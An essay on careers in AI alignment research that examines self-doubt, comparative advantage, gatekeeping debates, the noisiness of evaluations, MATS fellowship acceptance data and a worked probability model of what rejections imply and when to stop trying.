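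So newcomers need less coding skill than before, but paid work may be harder to get. This somewhat weakens the case for Nanda's advice to leave taste until later, since employers increasingly want taste. His order of learning can still be right, because people develop taste by doing projects, and AI tools let them do more. But working code is now weaker evidence that its author can program, so newcomers can better judge their ability by whether they chose a sensible question and caught the mistakes in the answer.

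### Comparative advantage

Suppose Ana can run four experiments or produce two write-ups a month, while Ben can do only one experiment or one write-up. Ana is better at both. Their team needs one write-up this month and as many experiments as possible.

| Who does the write-up | Ana's experiments | Ben's experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Ana could run two experiments in the half month she needs for a write-up, while Ben could run only one in the full month he needs. Ben therefore has a comparative advantage in writing, even though Ana writes twice as fast. Ben would have learned nothing about how to divide the work by asking "Am I as good as Ana?"

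Rodriguez also learned that her strengths lay in managing projects and analysing data. Lizka knew of someone who moved from academic work to operations, turned out to be great at it, and felt much less like an impostor. Managers at alignment organisations told MATS Research that demand was growing for staff who support research, run projects across organisations and turn technical findings into policy. Nanda thinks technically minded people too readily assume they must do technical research, when the field also needs civil servants, journalists and forecasters.

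The example assumes that Ana and Ben are both already on the team. If there is money for only one of them, a sensible employer would choose Ana, because she can run two experiments and write them up alone, while Ben would have no experiments to write up. Employers still choose people by absolute ability when jobs are scarce.

Supervision can have the same effect. If helping Ben takes a quarter of Ana's month, she runs three experiments, and the team still does better than if she had worked alone. If it takes half her month, she runs only two, and Ben adds nothing on net. The MATS Research interviews suggest that many organisations are near this point. They lack senior people with time to supervise, so they hire only people who need very little supervision. Comparative advantage is a good guide to what someone should do within the field, but it gives them little reason to expect a place in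 it.

### Being the best at a combination

Wentworth's later posts discouraged people, but in 2019 he wrote one of the more encouraging arguments, *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World*. LessWrong's *Pareto Efficiency* page lists it as the canonical post on the subject. He argues that becoming the world's best at one thing is difficult, and that it is much easier to become so good at two things that nobody is better at both. Economists call this being on the Pareto frontier, where anyone who is better at one skill is worse at the other.

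This is possible because skills can be combined in so many ways. A hundred specialties have only a hundred top places, but Wentworth counts about 10,000 pairs (4,950 if the order does not matter) and something like 10^30 combinations of any size. Most are useless. For example, few problems need both table tennis and sprinting, though statistics and the study of ageing look more promising together. A good combination is useful for many important problems, and few people with a similar mix of skills are slightly better at one of them.

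Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, recognised himself in this. He was far from the best video-maker or the most knowledgeable person on AI safety, but almost nobody else was trying to do both. He added that he could name several people who were better than him at both safety and public speaking, and who could do his job better if they wanted to, but they were busy with other work. Comparative advantage therefore helps explain his position, along with his mix of skills.

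Other readers saw limits to this argument. One pointed out that when a combination of skills proves fruitful, training courses start to teach both together, and the newcomer loses the advantage. Another calculated that a person in the top quarter at each skill would need about 16 unrelated skills to be unique among seven billion people, and almost no problem requires moderate ability in 16 subjects. An academic with good training in two very different fields had found no problems at their intersection. The argument works for people who are already strong in something that alignment lacks, but it is less help to a student who is fairly good at the same mathematics and programming as every other applicant.

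### Wei Dai and the missing failures

Wei Dai may be the strangest case of a doubter who underestimated themselves. As a first-year computer science student, Dai became worried about an eventual AI takeover after reading a Vernor Vinge novel. But Dai felt neither smart nor hard-working enough for a core field like AI safety, and assumed that plenty of better people would enter it. In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* (2025), Dai recalls taking no AI courses and choosing cryptography as a less central way to help, by making computer networks more secure.

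Dai went on to publish one of the first designs for a cryptocurrency, ten years before Bitcoin, and to propose updateless decision theory, an account of rational choice that alignment researchers still discuss. For two decades Dai also argued that unsolved philosophical problems would delay AI safety. For much of that time few others did, with better people either absent or working on something else.

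Dai had some reason for modesty after working in cryptography. As an intern, Dai struggled to learn a difficult factoring algorithm, then met another intern who had mastered it in the same three months and was already presenting an improvement. Dai decided that conceptual work was the better bet. Dai is not sure what explains the later success and does not rule out luck, but thinks the most plausible explanation is fairly high reasoning ability, freedom from an employer's pressures, and a habit of distrusting one's own ideas, learned in a field that punishes overconfidence. If that is right, self-doubt was useful for judging ideas, even though it was harmful when Dai was choosing a career.

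Readers hear a story like this because it ended well. Rodriguez, Leake and Nanda also found work they could do, and people who took the same advice and got nowhere seldom write posts about it. In *mats 9 retrospective and advice*, a participant in MATS in early 2026 recommends applying "even if you think you're not a great match", but that participant had got in, and reports that most people there worked ten to twelve hours on weekdays. Nanda observes that complete beginners on the programme often publish a paper at a top conference within months, but he had picked them from a larger pool. Because of this survivorship bias, these accounts can't show how often the advice works, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

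Dai had mentioned scoring in the 99th percentile on the SAT, the American college entrance test, as a sign of being smart but not world-class. One reader, who had scored in the 80th percentile on the LSAT, the law school entrance test, wondered whether there was any point in continuing if someone like Dai had felt inadequate. The percentiles are not comparable, since most people who sit the LSAT are graduates or close to graduating. But the reader also had other evidence to go on. They had worked in industry with word vectors, run some simple experiments on language models at home, and interviewed with safety organisations without getting a job. They had often thought that any money spent on them would do more good if it went to someone more talented.

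## Gatekeeping, unreliable evaluations and deciding when to stop

The reader who thought the money should go to someone more talented had accepted an idea often raised on the forums, that people below some level of ability should leave alignment to others. In late 2022 a student attacked that idea in a LessWrong post, *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*. The student had taken alignment seriously for about a year and was dropping out of Stanford to work on it.

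The post responded to an earlier one about "buying time", or delaying dangerous AI. The student took the earlier post to mean that people should stay in alignment research only if they ranked above a certain percentile, and found this deeply discouraging and overconfident. The student thought nobody could predict with much certainty, after someone's first year, how good a researcher they would become, because most people have not yet tried hard to improve.

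One commenter replied that the earlier post had not told all weaker researchers to stop. Another pointed out that a rule can be unpleasant and still be right, since the efforts of people who can't contribute don't help. The student called this a legitimate criticism and made a narrower claim, that people in effective altruism are far too confident in their ability to judge each other's potential.

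### The comparison with medicine

The student had written that no other productive community ranks people like this. A commenter replied that most high-stakes fields do. Medical schools turn away applicants with low grades or poor entrance exam scores, and the US military spends decades weeding out candidates for general. The commenter thought people should partly filter themselves, because bad alignment work can do harm and much alignment work happens outside institutions with established filters.

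Another participant explained that filtering makes more sense than training when nobody knows how to teach a skill, because a field can then only look for people who already have it. They said filtering matters most if an exceptional person is worth 1,000 times as much as a good one, and much less if the ratio is three to one. Wentworth, who blames recruitment for the field's lack of progress, would presumably expect the ratio to be high.

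One commenter agreed that filtering is important but replied that other selective communities rarely tell people so bluntly that they might not be smart enough. They guessed that too many people hear this and rule themselves out. This seriously weakens the medical comparison, because medical schools give applicants the same exam and have someone else mark it, while newcomers who self-filter have to guess both the standard and whether they meet it.

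Even medicine's filters are unreliable at the later stages. *A Critical Disconnect*, by Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues, compared application data with the later performance of new doctors at five emergency medicine training programmes, and found that the selection factors did not correlate with performance. The study suggests that selectors find it hard to rank people who have all cleared a high bar. It doesn't show that the earlier exams were useless, because these doctors had already got through medical school.

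### Two opposite testimonies

One commenter in the 2022 thread attended a 2015 workshop run by CFAR, an organisation that teaches reasoning skills. A senior member of the community told them that they were probably not smart enough for alignment, because they had avoided mathematics at school. By then the commenter had been studying mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months. Other senior people encouraged them to continue, and in 2017 the person who had discouraged them admitted the mistake.

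The commenter was almost certainly Lawrence Chan, who posts as LawrenceC and has worked at Redwood Research and METR. Chan tells the same story in a 2023 post, *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*.

Another commenter wished they had given up on AI safety earlier. They described themselves as a researcher below the threshold, and were glad to have left for a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning. They thought guides to the field might have helped by telling people below a certain level not to try, though they weren't sure they would have believed it. They wanted career advice written for the reader's benefit, covering pay and burnout, because existing advice also served the movement's goals.

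Someone asked whether this person had run out of funding and job offers or had only felt inadequate. The answer matters because failing to find funding is some evidence about a person's prospects, while feeling inadequate is very weak evidence. Either way, both testimonies can be true, but we can't tell from them how many people resemble Chan and how many resemble the commenter who left.

### Why quitting can feel forbidden

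Careless dismissals also change what newcomers worry about. One commenter said people start asking whether a high-status person thinks they can do the work, when they should be asking whether they can do it.

Another described a trap made of two thoughts: that the world will still burn, so any other job is pointless and a day off is a betrayal, and that you are not good enough, so you will only distract the people who matter. Someone who believes both feels guilty whether they stay or leave. But the size of the danger has no bearing on whether a particular person can reduce it, so the stakes alone can't oblige them to continue.

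Another comment distinguished people who are excited about alignment from people who work on it out of a vague sense of obligation. The commenter worried much less about the excited ones, even if they did not yet seem competent, because they might improve and at least found the work fulfilling. Someone replied that a person with no excitement at all is probably in the wrong job, however able they are. That seems right if the lack of interest lasts, but a few bad months can have other causes. Chan disliked the last two years of a PhD at Berkeley, partly because of depression during the pandemic, and then took leave to do safety research elsewhere.

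### How often evaluators get it wrong

Chan argued in a 2023 post that people take negative evaluations too seriously. Applications contain little information, and UC Berkeley expects first-round reviewers for its AI doctorate to spend only about ten minutes on each one. Research taste and motivation hardly show on a CV, and a coding interview favours anyone who has just solved a similar problem. A few minutes' conversation at a conference is even less reliable, because the other person may be busy, awkward or swayed by charm.

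Lawrence Chan considers poor performance in a job better evidence, but still far from conclusive, because people improve and because a bad manager or a personal crisis can ruin good work. A reader of his post agreed, and usually lowers their expectations only mildly when someone who did badly in one job moves to another. Another reader added that many safety researchers think their colleagues' work is useless or harmful. A newcomer can easily mistake a low opinion of their research topic for a low opinion of their ability.

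People also misjudge themselves. They know all their own failures but mostly hear about other people's successes, and they discount what they do well because it feels easy. Chan still thinks new researchers predict their future performance poorly, and advises them to gather more evidence.

Beth Barnes, who then ran the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, contributed a list of setbacks. She once spent most of a research internship stuck on a bug she had introduced, and concluded that she was not suited to technical research. One AI lab declined to extend her role and offered her a very junior operations job instead. She later learned to code well by using simple tools she understood.

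Such stories show that a bad start does not rule out success, but Chan heard them from people who had succeeded. An anonymous senior researcher provided better evidence by listing 60 junior people they had met before 2021, including those who had not succeeded. The researcher rated how promising each person had first seemed and how promising they seemed now, on a ten-point scale. The average change was only 0.05 points, so the first impressions were not biased overall. But the standard deviation was 1.37, which is large given that most ratings fell between 5 and 8. One of the two people who now looked best had originally seemed below average.

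The researcher reconstructed the early ratings from memory, so later knowledge may have influenced them. First impressions had some predictive value, since people who made the best ones usually stayed promising. They were least reliable for people with low initial ratings, who varied much more, and this is the group that matters to a newcomer who has had a bad first meeting.

### The charge of status play

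Some discouraging remarks may have little to do with evaluation. The reader who felt ashamed by the title of Tamsin Leake's *So you think you're not qualified to do technical alignment* had the same reaction to another LessWrong post, *You are probably not a good alignment researcher, and other blatant lies*. That post actually argued against discouraging people, specifically by telling them that anyone who would become a great researcher would not be stopped by some common obstacle, such as a productivity problem or an insecurity that everyone in the audience secretly has.

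The writer first suggested, uncharitably, that the remark is a barely acceptable way of claiming status, a lesser version of asking whether you are smarter than a famous researcher. The writer then guessed, more kindly, that the speaker has the insecurity too. Finally, the writer assumed the speaker was sincere and objected that intelligence scores do not explain how someone becomes good at research, since two mathematicians with the same IQ can have very different careers.

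The charge about motives is hard to test, and a speaker who wants status may still be right. The later objection is stronger, though a score can help predict results without explaining them. The main problem with the remark is that the listener can't check it. "You could not debug this experiment" is also discouraging, but the listener can test it by trying the experiment again next month.

### What the programmes' numbers show

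Most newcomers experience gatekeeping as a rejection email. For summer 2026, MATS received 2,203 applications and made 126 offers, or 5.7% (MATS, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*). A language model screened out about a tenth of the applicants, and MATS cut more than half of the rest based on scores for their written materials. Mentors then ranked 189 of the remaining 804. For summer 2025, MATS received 1,454 applications (MATS, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*), and the cohort had 98 fellows (MATS, *Summer 2025*).

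Acceptance rates at other programmes vary widely. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship, typically accepts about 3% of applicants and says similar programmes accept 1–5%. The applicant yeedrag (2025) reports in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* that SPAR, which matches people with mentors for research projects, accepts about 18%. SPAR first rejected yeedrag from every project because of a misunderstanding about its selection process, which emerged only when two mentors asked what had happened. The same applicant spent 22 hours on a MATS application without getting an offer. SPAR tells applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places.

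People who get into alignment programmes tend to do well. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field, and Constellation reports the same for over 80% of its first Astra fellowship cohort. Neither figure is compared with the outcomes of similar applicants who were rejected. Getting in also helps people succeed. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, which had 123 self-selected respondents, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with useful connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Rejected applicants miss these benefits, so rejection can hurt their prospects even if it doesn't reflect their ability.

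MATS has also checked how well its selection predicts performance. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* looked at a coding test that three cohorts took. In random pairs of one admitted and one rejected applicant, the admitted one had the higher score 70–78% of the time. But among those admitted, the score had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings (correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02). MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that all the application data together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings, with only 55 to 67 fellows in each cohort.

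The coding test could still be useful despite these results, because mentors rated only the people who got in. A commenter on *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* raised the same problem with a student fellowship. If a programme admits only high scorers, their scores differ too little to predict much. A test could therefore be good at identifying people who can't program but useless for ranking those who can. MATS similarly thinks that, for applications in general, fine distinctions near the top are largely guesswork.

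The most consistent predictor in MATS (2026), an overview of the whole analysis, was a reviewer's rating of the applicant's publication record. An exercise in research taste also looks useful. In MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, mentors ranked 47% of the applicants who did best on the exercise and 12% of those with the lowest grade. The grade was almost unrelated to the score from applicants' written materials, so it may measure something a CV misses. But the analysis shows only that the grade predicted which applicants mentors wanted, and nobody yet knows whether it predicts good research.

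Being rejected once is a poor reason to assume it will happen again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of new ones. Some of the returning applicants had probably improved, and others had learned how to write the application. People whose prospects had not changed may also have decided not to reapply, so the figures don't mean that reapplying more than doubles anyone's chances.

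### What a rejection is worth

An invented example shows how much a rejection should change someone's estimate of whether they would do well in alignment research. Suppose 30% of a programme's applicants would do well, and the programme accepts 15% of that group and 3% of the rest. Out of 1,000 applicants, it rejects 255 of the 300 who would do well and 679 of the 700 who would not. A rejected applicant therefore has a 255/934 chance of doing well, or about 27%, compared with 30% before the decision.

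| What the applicant knows | Chance of doing well |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| One rejection | 27% |
| Five independent rejections | 18% |
| Failed a work trial | 10% |
| Passed a work trial | 63% |
| One acceptance | 68% |

A rejection changes the estimate so little mainly because places are scarce. Even if the programme never accepted an unsuitable person, it would still reject 85% of the suitable ones, and a rejection would leave the estimate at about 27%. Acceptance is much stronger evidence than rejection because it is rare and five times as common among suitable people as among unsuitable ones.

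Each further rejection multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.97. After five rejections, odds of 3 to 7 fall to about 0.22 to 1, or 18%. This calculation assumes the five programmes judge independently, but real programmes read much the same CV and may dislike the same thing about it. If all five repeated one judgment, the estimate would stay at 27%. The right estimate is usually between 18% and 27%.

The work trial in the table passes 80% of suitable people and 20% of the others. Someone who fails it should lower their estimated chance of being suitable to about 10%, so one good trial is stronger evidence than five rejections. Real trials may be less accurate. When Barnes became a manager, she remained uncertain about people even after long trials, because she wanted to know how fast they would grow and because their results depended on how much attention she gave them.

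### A fair test and a time to stop

A useful trial has to resemble the job. Nanda's short projects do this on a small scale, and his MATS stream does it on a larger one. According to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), about 32 candidates spend five weeks in an online programme before he chooses who will continue. People testing themselves should do the parts of research they expect to find hard, and compare their later projects with their earlier ones, since improvement matters more than the starting level.

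Aspiring researchers also need feedback from someone who knows the work, which rejection letters seldom provide. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) compared letters from more than 20 organisations and found that almost all of them invited people to reapply, whatever the reason for the rejection. The post distinguishes near misses from people who need more training, people who applied to the wrong kind of programme, and long shots. Each group should do something different next, but many organisations send all four the same letter. Exceptions include ML4Good, which runs introductory courses and has seven versions of its letter, and MATS, which gave one applicant who reached the last stage detailed comments on their work test.

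A time limit helps with a problem that a_e_r raised on the EA Forum. They knew they had impostor syndrome but could not tell when the feeling was merited. They would ask themselves whether they had fully tried and failed, or had failed because they held back out of fear. This didn't help when they had half-tried several times and doubted they would ever manage more. They asked to hear from people who had quit a role and still thought quitting was right, but got only two answers, neither of which described such a case.

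Someone in that position can set a date, say three months away, and decide beforehand what would count as a good enough result. If fear still prevents a real attempt, they have learned that this work does not suit them under present conditions, though they have learned nothing about their intelligence. That can be reason enough to do something else or to get help with the fear first. The decision is easier with a tolerable alternative, such as the machine learning job that the second commenter was glad to have, because a person with no other plan has a strong motive to explain away a bad result.

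How much evidence should make someone stop depends on how bad quitting wrongly would be compared with staying wrongly. If W is the harm from quitting wrongly and S is the harm from staying wrongly, continuing makes sense when the chance of doing well is above S/(S + W). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If quitting wrongly is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20%, so the invented applicant should continue after one rejection and stop after failing the work trial. Even at a threshold of 50%, a short trial is worth doing, because passing it would raise the applicant's chance of doing well from 30% to 63% and change the decision from stopping to continuing.

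Giving up too early and staying too long also harm different people. The field may lose a great deal when a rare, excellent researcher gives up. When an unsuitable one stays, the field loses mainly some supervision time, unless their work does harm, but the researcher loses years of income and may burn out. Programme organisers therefore have reason to encourage attempts that are bad for some of the people who make them, and newcomers should consider what they themselves could lose. Quitting is at least easier to reverse than losing several years. MATS encourages rejected applicants to try again, does not count earlier applications against them, and says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times.
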